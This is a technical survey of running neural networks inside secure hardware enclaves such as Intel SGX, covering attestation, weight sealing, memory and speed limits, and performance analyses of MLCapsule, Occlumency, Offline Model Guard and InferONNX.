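# Running neural networks in secure enclaves: speed and weight secrecy in MLCapsule, eNNclave and related designs

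## Running a model on a machine its owner does not control

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected part of a processor, with memory that nothing else on the machine, not even the operating system, should be able to read. Since about 2016, researchers have used TEEs to run neural networks, usually to hide the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and determine what the network computes. Weights are expensive to produce, and on an ordinary computer whoever controls the machine can copy them at almost no cost while the network runs.

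Control of the machine becomes a problem when the weights and the data belong to different parties. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) gives the example of spam filtering. A specialised firm trains a classifier and regards it as intellectual property; it may also have signed non-disclosure agreements with the suppliers of its training data. Its customers are reluctant to hand over all their email. But the classifier has to process the email on a machine that one of the two parties controls. Providers could also lose revenue. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) points out that they charge by the query (Google's image service cost $1.50 per 1,000 queries at the time), and a customer with a copy of the model can query it without limit.

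### The user's device and the cloud server

In the on-device setting, the provider ships the model to the user's phone or laptop, as in MLCapsule and eNNclave. The inputs never leave the device, so the design must keep the weights secret from whoever holds the device. *SoK*, a survey of AI on mobile devices by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes attackers who extract complete models by reverse engineering an app or dumping the device's memory. The attacker may also be someone other than the customer. Schlögl and Böhme consider a company that installs face recognition on its staff laptops. A thief who reads the weights off a stolen laptop could reconstruct noisy but recognisable pictures of employees, so in this case hiding the weights also protects the training data.

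In the cloud setting, the user sends inputs to a server that runs the model, and has to worry about the server's operator. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, name three properties that a user or provider might want. Integrity means that the operator cannot pass off a wrong answer as the model's, except with tiny probability. Privacy means that the operator learns nothing about the input. Model privacy depends on who owns the model. If the user supplied it, the operator should learn nothing about it beyond such things as its approximate size, and if the operator owns it, the user should learn only what the answers reveal. Slalom hides the inputs from the operator but not the weights. That is reasonable when the operator owns the model, but it does not protect the weights of a provider who rents someone else's server. A speed comparison between Slalom and MLCapsule therefore compares systems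 that keep different information secret.

Models now often run on rented servers, which can expose both the user's data and the model owner's weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, without protection, a language model's prompts, generated text and weights sit unencrypted in the host's memory, where the operator, or anyone else with enough privilege or physical access, can read them.

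Two cryptographic methods address this conflict without special hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot decrypt, and multi-party computation divides the work so that no participant sees everything. MLCapsule, eNNclave and the related papers reject both as too slow for large networks. Gazelle, a cryptographic system from 2018, needed 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of traffic to classify one small image with an eight-layer network, while Tramèr and Boneh classified 450 images a second with the same network inside a TEE.

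### What an enclave guarantees

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document, defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the code. Unauthorised parties include other programs, the operating system, system administrators and the owner of the hardware.

Most of the early neural-network designs used Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX). An enclave is a program and its data running inside such a TEE. The rest of the machine, including the operating system and any ordinary graphics processor (GPU), is called the normal world. According to *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016), SGX is designed to keep its guarantees even when all the privileged software on the computer is malicious. The processor encrypts enclave data before writing it to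 the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. Software in the normal world can start the enclave's code only by making an enclave call (an ECALL in SGX) to a fixed entry point, much as a program calls a library function.

The guarantees have limits. The processor has to load an enclave's program unencrypted, so a user can normally read which layers a network has and in what order. MLCapsule accepts this and treats only the weights as confidential. The hardware also doesn't guarantee that the enclave will run, since the operating system can refuse to start it. Early chips had little enclave memory, which greatly affects speed. Finally, the guarantees assume that an attacker cannot infer secrets from timing or power use, or extract them from the chip with a sophisticated physical attack.

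### The life of a hidden model

An enclave program ships without secrets, and the provider sends the weights once it knows what is running on the remote machine. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013), Intel's account of SGX, describes the sequence that MLCapsule and eNNclave adapt.

1. Loading. The user downloads the enclave program, and an ordinary application asks the processor to build the enclave. As it does so, the processor records the contents of every page of memory, the page's position and its security settings, and condenses this log into a 256-bit digest, the enclave's measurement. Changing a single instruction gives a different measurement.

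2. Attestation. The provider now needs a signed proof from the hardware that this particular program is running inside a genuine TEE. It sends a fresh random challenge, so that nobody can replay an old proof. The enclave generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and ties the public one to its measurement in a report. A special enclave from Intel checks that the report came from the same processor and signs it. The provider verifies Intel's signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The public key has to be part of the signed report, or the user could swap in a key of their own and receive weights they could decrypt.

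3. Sending the weights. The provider encrypts the weights with the enclave's public key. The user's computer relays the encrypted file but cannot open it.

4. Sealing. An enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, so it has to store the weights on the user's disk. It encrypts them with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and from the enclave's identity. Only the same enclave on the same processor can derive that key again. SGX also offers a looser rule that lets later versions signed by the same author open the file, which makes updates possible.

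5. Answering queries. The application passes the sealed weights and an input to the enclave, which decrypts the weights, computes, and returns the answer. The provider need not be online.

In MLCapsule the enclave can also count queries and stop answering once the customer has used up a paid allowance. But the customer controls the disk and could restore an older sealed file with a lower count, which is called a rollback attack. SGX alone does not detect this, so the provider needs another safeguard, such as a hardware counter that only goes up.

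MLCapsule protects the user's data from the provider by simpler means. The user can inspect the enclave program before running it, and any message from the enclave to the provider would have to pass through software the user controls.

On a cloud server, it is the user who asks for the attestation, then sends the input over an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service of this type, which runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt.

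The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that manufacturers have since restricted these extensions to their server processors, although earlier generations of SGX were available on consumer machines. ANSSI also excludes TrustZone, Arm's TEE, from its discussion because it does not provide the remote attestation that step 2 requires. A designer therefore cannot assume that a new laptop or phone supports the five steps above, even though a 2018 desktop could carry them out.

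### Layers, weights and fine-tuning

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Most of the arithmetic happens in linear layers, which multiply their input by weights and add up the products.

In a dense layer, every output depends on every input. If the input x has m numbers and the output has n, the weights form an m × n matrix W. The layer computes xᵀW, which takes m × n multiplications, one for each weight, and usually adds a constant called the bias to each output.

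A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Suppose the image is h pixels high and w wide, with c numbers (channels) at each pixel, and the layer produces d channels using k × k filters. Then the layer has k² × c × d weights. It applies all of them at every position, so it needs h × w × k² × c × d multiplications.

The two types put very different loads on a processor. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that several of the designs use as a test case, contains examples of both:

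| Layer in VGG-16 | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Convolutional, 3 × 3 filters, 64 channels in and out, 224 × 224 pixels | 37,000 | 1.85 billion |

Convolutional layers take up much of the time needed to run a network, while dense layers take up much of the memory. About 124 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights are in the three dense layers at the end of the network. A designer with a small enclave and a fast GPU outside it may therefore consider running the convolutions on the GPU.

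Activation functions sit between the linear layers. They are simple non-linear operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Tramèr and Boneh measured only about 1.5% of VGG-16's computation in its non-linear parts. The word "activations" also refers to the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. These can be as sensitive as the input, since they are computed from it.

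Providers often start from a network that someone else has pre-trained on a large general dataset and published, then continue training it on their own, smaller dataset. This is called fine-tuning, a form of transfer learning. In image classifiers, the early layers tend to pick out general features and change little, while the last layers make the decisions specific to the task. Schlögl and Böhme use this to decide which layers need protecting. If the provider freezes the early layers during fine-tuning, they remain identical to the published ones and contain nothing secret. These layers form a public backbone, and all the private information is in the layers after it. If the provider lets every layer change, private information can spread through the whole network, and an attacker can download the published original and compare the two.

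### From white-box to black-box access

An attacker has white-box access to a model when they can see its weights, and black-box access when they can only send queries and read the answers. Most of the designs that hide weights are meant to limit the attacker to black-box access, so that a model on the user's own machine reveals no more than one behind a provider's web service.

Hanzlik and colleagues defined this aim formally. An adversary interacts with either the real MLCapsule or a simulation. In the simulation, the encrypted file contains a zero in place of the weights, and the answers come from querying the model as if it were on a server. MLCapsule keeps the model secret if no efficient adversary can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. Anything an attacker could do with the enclave, they could then also do against the web service. The proof assumes that nobody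 can forge an attestation and that the encryption is sound. It also treats the hardware as ideal, so it does not cover attackers who extract data from the chip itself.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, adopt a stricter version in which the user sees only the predicted label ("cat") and not the model's confidence in it. They checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them returned only labels. In their experiments, an attacker with access to all the weights could make a copy of the model about 4.2 times as accurate as a copy made from labels alone. Membership inference (working out whether a given record was in the training data) was about 1.4 times as accurate with the weights as with labels alone. The attacker could make only a small number of queries, fewer than 1% of the number of training examples, and more queries would narrow the gap in copy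 accuracy.

Model stealing means building a copy of a model from its answers, from exposed weights, or from both. Hiding the weights does not prevent it, because a black-box attack needs only the answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated such attacks against commercial services from Amazon and BigML. In the simplest case, a logistic regression model with weights w and bias b returns a probability p for an input x, where log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to recover a model with d weights. This method does not work on deep networks, so the attacker usually collects many answers and trains a copy to imitate them. According to Zhang and colleagues, this typically takes tens of thousands of queries and gives a less accurate result. Returning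 only labels makes the attack harder but not impossible. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites work from 2024 by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who recovered part of the weights of large production language models through queries alone.

An enclave does not stop an attacker from copying a model by querying it, because the attacker uses the model exactly as a customer would. Moving the model offline may even help the attacker. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as traffic monitoring, since each query looks innocent and only the accumulation is suspicious. A provider whose model runs on the customer's laptop sees no traffic, so any monitoring or limit on queries has to run inside the enclave. It is unclear how much the provider loses by this, since *Caliber* (2026) starts from the premise that even a provider who sees every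 query, along with its account and timing, cannot reliably tell theft from heavy legitimate use.

Membership inference also still works with black-box access. Schlögl and Böhme cite an experiment in which returning only labels cut an attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%, on a task where guessing would score 50%, but that attack relied on confidence scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs only labels. It repeatedly alters a record slightly and measures how much change it takes to flip the label, because labels tend to be harder to flip for records the model was trained on. This worked as well as attacks that use confidence scores. Of the defences tested, only differential privacy (adding calibrated noise during training) and strong regularisation (penalising large weights) meaningfully reduced the leak. The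 provider has to apply either defence during training, before the model goes into an enclave.

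## Why neural networks run slowly inside an enclave

A neural network performs the same multiplications inside an enclave as outside it, but it runs more slowly for seven reasons: enclave memory is small, that memory is encrypted, each enclave call copies data, stored weights must be decrypted, the network runs on a single CPU thread, optimised libraries are missing, and there is no GPU. Some of these add microseconds and others add seconds. Several are specific to particular chips or software, so a different enclave may not have them.

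### Too little memory

Early SGX chips reserve 128 MB of memory for all enclaves together. The processor's own bookkeeping takes about a quarter of it, which leaves 90 to 96 MB for programs and data, although Schlögl and Böhme allocated about 120 MB in their tests. An enclave that needs more must use paging, in which the processor encrypts a 4 KB page, the operating system moves it to ordinary memory, and the processor decrypts and checks it when the enclave needs it again.

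Swapping a page of SGX enclave memory takes about 40,000 processor cycles, compared with about 200 to reach data already in enclave memory, according to *VAULT*, a 2018 study by Taassori, Shafiee and Balasubramonian. Those cycles are spent switching to the operating system, copying the page, and updating the records that let the processor detect tampering. In the study's simulations of memory-intensive programs, SGX with paging was on average 5.5 times slower than the same machine without protection.

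VGG-16 shows what this means for a neural network. Its 138 million weights take four bytes each, or about 550 MB, several times the available enclave memory. Moving all of them into the enclave once costs:

- 550 MB ÷ 4 KB per page ≈ 134,000 pages
- 134,000 pages × 40,000 cycles ≈ 5.4 billion cycles
- 5.4 billion cycles ÷ 3.4 billion cycles per second ≈ 1.6 seconds

The clock speed is that of the desktop processor in the Slalom experiments. The 1.6 seconds pass before the network does any arithmetic, and the delay may recur with every image. The layers run in a fixed order, and the operating system has probably evicted the early layers by the time the last one finishes, so they must be loaded again for the next image.

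The three dense layers take about 1.4 of the 1.6 seconds but do less than 1% of the network's multiplications. The first has 103 million weights, or 411 MB, so even one layer can be too large for the enclave.

The calculation also leaves out working memory. In *Occlumency* (2019), Lee, Lin and colleagues found that VGG-16 needs about 1 GB in total, because the usual method of computing convolutions makes large temporary copies of the data. They moved Caffe, a standard deep-learning framework, into an SGX enclave on a four-core server and used it to run eight image networks with paging. The networks ran 6.4 times slower than outside the enclave on the same machine. On Windows, which did not support paging for enclaves, networks of this size could not run.

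### Encryption, copying and decryption

Data that fits in enclave memory still takes longer to reach than ordinary data, because the processor decrypts and checks each block as it arrives from the memory chips. Weisse, Bertacco and Austin (2017), in *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls*, measured the difference on a 4 GHz desktop chip. They cleared the relevant data from the processor's cache before each measurement, so every access went to memory.

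| Operation | Enclave memory (cycles) | Ordinary memory (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Read 2 KB in sequence | 1,124 | 727 |
| Write 2 KB in sequence | 6,875 | 6,458 |
| Read 8 bytes | 400 | 308 |
| Write 8 bytes | 575 | 481 |

A dense layer reads its weights in sequence, and sequential reads took 55% longer. For all 550 MB of VGG-16, that would add about 0.03 seconds at 3.4 GHz, a fiftieth of the time paging adds. Convolutional layers should slow down less, since they use each weight thousands of times and can keep it in the processor's cache, where it is already decrypted. Larger buffers increased the access time more in these tests, by up to 102%.

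Each call into an enclave adds a fixed delay. The processor must save the state of the ordinary program, check the enclave's control structures and load the enclave's state, then switch back afterwards. Weisse and colleagues measured 8,600 to 17,000 cycles for a call that did nothing, depending on what was in the cache, against 150 cycles for an ordinary call to the operating system. Even 17,000 cycles is only about four microseconds, so the delay is negligible if a program calls the enclave once per image. It matters more in a design such as Hanzlik and colleagues' MLCapsule, which treats each layer as a separate enclave computation.

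Each call also copies its input into enclave memory. A 224 × 224 colour image takes up 0.6 MB as 32-bit numbers, but the output of VGG-16's first layer takes up 12.8 MB. A program that enters the enclave between layers therefore copies far more than one that passes in the original image, and the copy takes up scarce enclave memory. Weisse and colleagues reduced the fixed overhead per call to about 620 cycles by keeping a thread running inside the enclave that checks shared ordinary memory for new requests. This thread occupies a processor core that could do other work.

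The enclave also has to decrypt the sealed weights. A program that keeps the model in memory does this once, at startup, but one with too little memory has to do it repeatedly. *InferONNX* (Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, 2025) compared an enclave that already held the model with one that loaded and decrypted it from disk for every request. Loading made small models 1.4 to 1.8 times slower and large ones 3.8 to 6.2 times slower. These figures include disk reads, decryption and the paging that a large incoming file causes, which the experiment did not measure separately. Outside the enclave, loading unencrypted models from disk made the same program 1.3 to 2 times slower, so disk reads explain only part of the delay.

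### One thread, plain code and no GPU

An ordinary machine-learning program spreads its work over all the processor's cores. An early SGX enclave cannot create threads, although the application outside can send several of its own threads in. Tramèr and Boneh tried classifying up to four images at once on a four-core machine. Four threads nearly quadrupled throughput outside the enclave, but inside it they gave no improvement for VGG-16 and less than 1.5 times the throughput for MobileNet, a much smaller network designed for phones. They attributed this to memory, since each thread needs its own working space and together the threads quickly exceed the limit. The other common approach is to split the work of a single layer among several threads, which they did not test inside an enclave.

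A lack of libraries can slow a network far more than a lack of threads. Frameworks such as TensorFlow depend on the operating system for files, threads and memory, and code in an enclave cannot call it directly. Tramèr and Boneh therefore wrote a small library on top of Eigen, an optimised package for matrix arithmetic. Their library ran about as fast as TensorFlow on a CPU outside the enclave. Lee and colleagues adapted Caffe, changing or adding 3,388 lines of its code and 2,570 lines in its supporting libraries.

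Poorly optimised code can run very slowly in an enclave. Schlögl and Böhme wrote their enclave layers in plain C, and a slimmed-down VGG-16 took 125 seconds in the enclave, compared with 0.074 seconds in TensorFlow outside it. Paging cannot explain this, because their program avoids it by loading one layer's weights at a time. They attributed the gap to the limits of the enclave hardware and to less optimised code. The code must account for most of the difference, because Lee and colleagues ran the full VGG-16 in an enclave in under two seconds on an older processor.

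Standard frameworks are also too big for early enclaves. According to Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis, PyTorch takes up about 760 MB and TensorFlow 1.3 GB before any model is loaded. They instead used a compact 46 MB engine, which took up 59 MB with its supporting files and left about 41 MB for the model.

An SGX enclave cannot protect computation on an ordinary GPU, so the CPU has to do all the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues ran their networks unprotected on an Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU, in batches of 1 to 64 images. The GPU was about 18 times faster than their optimised enclave for GoogLeNet and the ResNets, and about 125 times faster for AlexNet and the VGG networks. A GPU may not help with an occasional single image, and on Schlögl and Böhme's machine it was slower than the CPU.

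### Where "50 times slower" comes from

The common claim that a neural network runs about 50 times slower inside an enclave comes from a table in the Slalom paper. Tramèr and Boneh compared several ways of running a network on an untrusted server, and listed an unprotected GPU as having at least 50 times the throughput of a network running entirely inside an SGX enclave. In their example, MobileNet processed 16 images a second in the enclave and 900 on the GPU, a ratio of 56.

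The enclave ran on one thread of a four-core desktop processor, an Intel Core i7-6700, while the GPU was a high-end TITAN XP. The ratio therefore reflects both the slowdown from protection and the difference between one CPU core and a fast GPU, and the hardware difference is probably the larger part. MobileNet has only 4.2 million weights (17 MB), which fit in enclave memory, so the largest slowdown in early SGX, which came from exceeding that memory, hardly affects this example.

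The measured slowdown depends on the baseline. Lee and colleagues found that an enclave with paging ran 6.4 times slower than the same CPU without protection. Compared with a GPU, the slowdown ranges from 18 to 125 times, depending heavily on the network. Although Tramèr and Boneh's GPU drew 85 watts and the enclave's processor 30, the GPU was about 18 times more energy-efficient per image. They also pointed out that an operator could raise the enclave's throughput by adding processors.

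The figure of 50 is therefore a fair estimate of how much speed a cloud operator lost in 2018 by moving a small image classifier from a good GPU to one core of an SGX desktop. It does not apply to a laptop that would have used its CPU anyway, or to an enclave with more memory and more threads.

### Three ways to run the whole model

Several groups kept the entire computation inside the TEE and tried to make it faster. Their results are hard to compare directly because the systems differ in what they keep secret and in their baselines.

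Occlumency is a cloud system that protects the user's input and every intermediate result. Lee and colleagues assumed that the model is public, so they left the weights unencrypted in ordinary memory. A loader copies them one layer at a time into a buffer of up to 50 MB inside the enclave, splitting large dense layers into blocks. This avoids paging, which requires encryption and switches to the operating system. The loader also brings in each layer just before it is used, whereas the operating system has no information about the order of the layers.

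Anyone who controls the server could alter weights in ordinary memory. The enclave therefore computes a short fingerprint (a hash) of each block it has copied and compares it with a stored value. Copying, checking and computing run in three parallel threads, which reduced the time per image by 17.5% on average. Occlumency uses xxHash, a fast hash function that was not designed to withstand deliberate forgery, so an attacker might be able to construct altered weights that pass the check. A cryptographic hash would prevent this but would take longer.

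Convolutions needed separate treatment. Caffe turns a convolution into one large matrix multiplication by copying out the patch of the image under each position of the filter. With 3 × 3 filters this repeats each number up to nine times, and VGG-16's second layer needs 116 MB for the copies alone. Occlumency splits the patch matrix I and the filter matrix K into n matching parts and adds up the partial products:

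O = I₁K₁ + I₂K₂ + … + IₙKₙ

The result O is the same, but only one part has to be in memory at a time. The program doubles n until each part takes up less than 32 MB. For this layer, that gives four parts of 29 MB each.

Together, these changes made networks run 3.6 times faster in the enclave than they did with paging. They still took 72% longer on average than in unprotected Caffe on the same CPU, from 22% longer for GoogLeNet to 113% in the worst case. Much of the remaining slowdown came from copying weights, and networks with large dense layers were the slowest. But Occlumency does not help a provider that wants to keep its weights secret. Lee and colleagues write that such a provider would have to load the whole model into the enclave and accept the paging.

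*Offline Model Guard* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) hides the weights on a phone-class chip. It uses SANCTUARY, a research design that relies on Arm's TrustZone hardware to reserve one processor core and a region of memory for a protected program. SANCTUARY adds the attestation that TrustZone lacks, so the provider can release the model's key only to a genuine enclave. The protected program can also receive sound directly from the microphone, which an SGX enclave cannot do.

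The 49 kB test model recognised ten spoken words, such as "yes" and "stop". On a HiKey 960 development board, it processed 100 one-second recordings in 387 milliseconds with protection and 379 without, a 2% slowdown on the same core. Accuracy was 75% in both cases. Such a small slowdown is plausible because the protected program runs on an ordinary core at full speed and has no small reserved memory area to overflow. But a 49 kB model uses very little memory. Bayerl and colleagues argue that the design has no inherent memory limit and could run Google's 80 MB dictation model, though they did not try it. They also assume that nobody attacks the hardware physically, whereas SGX encrypts its memory to guard against someone who reads the memory chips. They needed a development board because most phone makers do not give outside developers access to TrustZone.

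InferONNX hides the weights of larger models on an early SGX chip. It takes models in ONNX, a common file format that describes a network as a graph of operations. Before deployment, Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis measure each operation and group consecutive ones into partitions small enough for enclave memory, giving especially demanding operations their own partitions. The server stores the partitions encrypted on disk. For each request, the enclave loads, decrypts and runs one partition at a time, passing each output to the next partition.

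| Model | Size on disk (MB) | Partitions | Speed-up over loading and running the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 4.8 | 3 | about none |
| MobileNet V2 | 13.5 | 6 | about none |
| DenseNet121 | 31.2 | 31 | 1.46 |
| EfficientNet Lite4 | 49.5 | 36 | 1.48 |
| Inception V3 | 90.9 | 23 | 2.64 |
| EfficientNet V2 | 451 | 77 | 4.04 |

The baseline for these speed-ups is an enclave that loads and decrypts the complete model for every request. This is slow, so partitioning looks better than it would against a server that keeps the model loaded. The paper also reports that InferONNX is at most 3.65 times slower than unprotected execution, but this figure comes from an enclave that already held all of EfficientNet V2 and relied on paging. That model took 1.26 seconds unprotected, so the paging enclave needed about 4.6 seconds. The published ratios imply that the partitioned version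 took between 4.4 and 7.0 seconds, or 3.5 to 5.6 times the unprotected time. Partitioning is clearly worthwhile for a server that offers many models and cannot keep them all in memory, but it may gain nothing over paging for a server with a single model.

It also cannot split a single operation, so VGG-16's first dense layer, at 411 MB, would still overflow the enclave, though Occlumency's method of cutting a layer into blocks could be added.

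### Larger enclave memory on servers

Intel had reason to keep enclave memory small, because a larger memory takes more work to protect against tampering. Encryption alone does not stop someone with physical access from recording a block of encrypted memory and putting the old copy back after the program has changed the block. To detect this, early SGX chips keep a version counter for each block and protect the counters with a tree of further counters, whose root never leaves the processor. A larger memory needs a taller tree, and each access may require more reads. Taassori and colleagues simulated SGX with the same kind of tree extended to all of a computer's memory. Programs ran 1.71 times slower than without protection, which was much faster than with paging, but the tree and its checksums used up a quarter of the memory.

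Intel's third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors, released in 2021, support up to 512 GB of enclave memory per processor. Lee and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that the limit might rise to something like 256 MB but was unlikely to grow much further, since other programs can't use memory reserved for enclaves. Intel raised the limit by removing the integrity tree. The newer processors still encrypt enclave memory, but they no longer detect every replay of old data by someone tampering with the memory chips. Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis therefore describe the newer SGX as protecting fully against software attacks but only partly against physical ones, and they ran their 2025 experiments on the older version.

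For the networks discussed here, the enlargement removes paging, the largest memory-related slowdown. VGG-16 fits many times over, so the 1.6 seconds per image disappear. The enclave can decrypt the weights once and keep them, and it has room for a full-sized framework and a separate working space for each of several threads. Newer versions of SGX also let a running enclave add memory and threads. Library operating systems, which supply inside the enclave the system functions that an ordinary program expects, have made it easier to use existing optimised code.

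Memory encryption and enclave calls still add time, though little for a program that enters the enclave once per query. The enclave also still lacks a GPU, which now accounts for most of the speed gap between an SGX server and the fastest unprotected hardware. The change doesn't help laptops and phones, because newer consumer processors no longer have SGX.

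## MLCapsule: every layer in the enclave, one at a time

MLCapsule runs a whole neural network inside an SGX enclave on the user's own computer. To fit within the enclave's small memory, it loads one layer's weights at a time. The weights are encrypted whenever they are outside the enclave, so the provider does not have to make any part of the network public. Hanzlik and colleagues built a prototype on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor, starting from Tramèr and Boneh's code for Slalom.

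Setup consists of attestation, delivery of the weights and sealing. The user can then go offline. The service application, an ordinary program on the user's computer, starts the enclave and manages files. The user can write it themselves or get it from someone they trust, because the design does not rely on it to keep the weights secret.

In the inference phase, the service application passes the enclave the sealed weights one layer at a time until the enclave returns an answer. In the 2019 version of their paper, Hanzlik and colleagues describe working layer by layer as optional. In the version published in 2021, they say it is necessary because the enclave's memory is limited.

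### Inside one layer

The prototype wraps each ordinary layer in code that handles the encrypted weights. A call to a wrapped layer has five steps, and the published timings cover all of them:

1. Allocate enclave memory for the layer.
2. Copy the sealed weights into the enclave, since unsealing fails on data outside it.
3. Unseal the weights, which decrypts them and checks that nobody has altered them.
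4. Compute the layer with the ordinary routine.
5. Free the memory.

During steps 2 and 3, the enclave holds both an encrypted and a decrypted copy of the weights. For a dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each copy takes 64 MB. The total of 128 MB exceeds the 90 MB available, and the layer took about a second.

Hanzlik and colleagues fixed this by encrypting the weights in 2 MB chunks. The enclave then needed only 68 MB, about 4 MB more than the decrypted matrix, and the time fell to 0.097 seconds. (The 2021 version gives 0.097 milliseconds, a misprint, since its table lists 96.8 milliseconds.) The prototype uses chunks only for data larger than 48 MB, which in VGG-16 means the first two dense layers.

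### Weight reuse and the cost of dense layers

Dense layers ran 12 to 25 times slower in MLCapsule than outside the enclave on the same CPU, while most convolutional layers ran about 1.2 times slower. The table lists each layer's measured times, averaged over 100 runs, along with its number of weights and how many times it uses each weight. All the convolutions have 3 × 3 filters.

| Layer | Weights | Uses of each weight per image | MLCapsule (ms) | Outside enclave (ms) | Slowdown |
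|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 64 channels, 224 × 224 | 37,000 | 50,176 | 80 | 66 | 1.21 |
| Convolution, 128 channels, 112 × 112 | 147,000 | 12,544 | 70 | 63 | 1.11 |
| Convolution, 256 channels, 56 × 56 | 590,000 | 3,136 | 55 | 54 | 1.02 |
| Convolution, 512 channels, 28 × 28 | 2.4 million | 784 | 61 | 51 | 1.20 |
| Convolution, 512 channels, 14 × 14 | 2.4 million | 196 | 30 | 13 | 2.31 |
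| Dense, 4,096 inputs and outputs | 16.8 million | 1 | 97 | 4.6 | 21 |

The enclave copies and unseals each weight once per query, however often the layer uses it. Unsealing therefore takes more time per multiplication in a dense layer, which uses each weight once, than in a convolutional layer, which uses each weight hundreds or thousands of times.

The dense layer in the table shows how large that cost is. MLCapsule adds 92 milliseconds for 16.8 million weights, or about 5.5 nanoseconds per weight, while the multiplication itself takes about 0.28 nanoseconds. If u is the time to copy in and unseal a weight, m the time for one multiplication and r the number of times the layer uses each weight, then

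slowdown ≈ 1 + u / (r × m)

With r = 1 this gives about 21, which matches the measurement. At the same rate, unsealing the 2.4 million weights of the last convolution in the table would take 13 of its 17 extra milliseconds, while unsealing the first convolution's weights would take only 0.2 of its 14. The rest of the first convolution's extra time probably comes from handling its input and output in encrypted memory, since each takes up 12.8 MB.

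Hanzlik and colleagues also compiled the code without optimisation, and the dense layers were then only about three times slower inside the enclave than outside. For the largest dense layer, the enclave added 88 milliseconds without optimisation and 92 with it, while optimisation cut the time outside the enclave from 41 milliseconds to 4.6. The measurements therefore fit a nearly fixed delay that became a much larger multiple of the baseline. This is a simpler explanation than the one the researchers suspected, that the compiler optimises code less well when it contains SGX library calls.

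A separate experiment on Microsoft's cloud servers supports the weight-reuse explanation. Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, timed VGG-16's first dense layer at 0.028 seconds outside an SGX enclave and 1.131 seconds inside. They attributed the whole difference to loading the weights. Their enclave relied on paging, but it also had to decrypt every weight for every image. Storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers cut the time by about half and left the network's accuracy at 70.4%.

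The same change should help MLCapsule, since it would halve the data to unseal. Processing several inputs together would also help, though not for someone who wants to classify a single photo. A spam filter that checked 20 messages at once would use each weight 20 times, so by the formula above, its dense layers would be about 2 times slower instead of 21.

Hanzlik and colleagues reported that the complete VGG-16 network took 1,145 milliseconds in MLCapsule and 736 outside the enclave, or 1.55 times as long. MobileNet took 427 milliseconds in MLCapsule and 197 outside, or 2.2 times as long. The MobileNet result is hard to explain because the network consists mostly of separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own and then mix the channels, and individual layers of this type took only 1.0 to 1.5 times as long in the enclave. Unsealing MobileNet's 4.2 million weights should account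 for only about 23 of the 230 extra milliseconds.

MLCapsule's non-enclave baseline may also be slow. Tramèr and Boneh processed 16 MobileNet images a second, or about 62 milliseconds each, inside an enclave on the same model of processor. MLCapsule's code took three times as long outside an enclave.

### The layer that does not fit

VGG-16's first dense layer has 103 million weights (411 MB), more than four times the memory the enclave has. Chunks shrink the buffer for the encrypted data, but the prototype still allocates memory for the full decrypted matrix, so the layer still does not fit. Hanzlik and colleagues write that they used chunks for this layer but do not explain how it ran.

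The enclave may have relied on paging, but then the layer should have taken more than a second, as it did for Truong and colleagues, and the whole network took only 0.41 seconds longer in MLCapsule than outside. The prototype may instead have multiplied each chunk as it arrived and then discarded it. This would fit in memory, but at 5.5 nanoseconds per weight, unsealing alone would take 0.57 seconds, which is also more than the 0.41-second difference. A reduced version of VGG-16 would explain the timing, though the paper mentions no such change.

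The single-layer timings are therefore more reliable than the VGG-16 figure, and a full-sized VGG-16 may well take longer than 1,145 milliseconds. The 2021 version omits the timings for both complete networks.

### What the secrecy proof covers

For their secrecy proof, Hanzlik and colleagues model the enclave as ideal hardware running a program with a "setup" command, which creates a pair of keys and outputs the public one, and a "classify" command, which decrypts the weights, runs the network and outputs the answer. The game that defines "ML model secrecy" has an attacker, who plays the user, and a challenger, who plays the provider:

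1. The challenger trains a model and tells the attacker its architecture but not its weights.
2. The attacker sends a request containing a public key and an attestation.
3. The challenger returns the weights, encrypted with that key, or, in the simulated version, an encrypted zero.
4. The attacker submits as many inputs as they like. The enclave answers or, in the simulated version, the challenger does.
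5. The attacker guesses which version they are in.

To show that the attacker can do no better than guess, the proof turns the real version into the simulated one through small changes, none of which the attacker can detect. The first change stops the game if the attacker presents a valid attestation without having run the genuine program, which is only possible by forging the attestation. In every other case, the private key must be inside the enclave.

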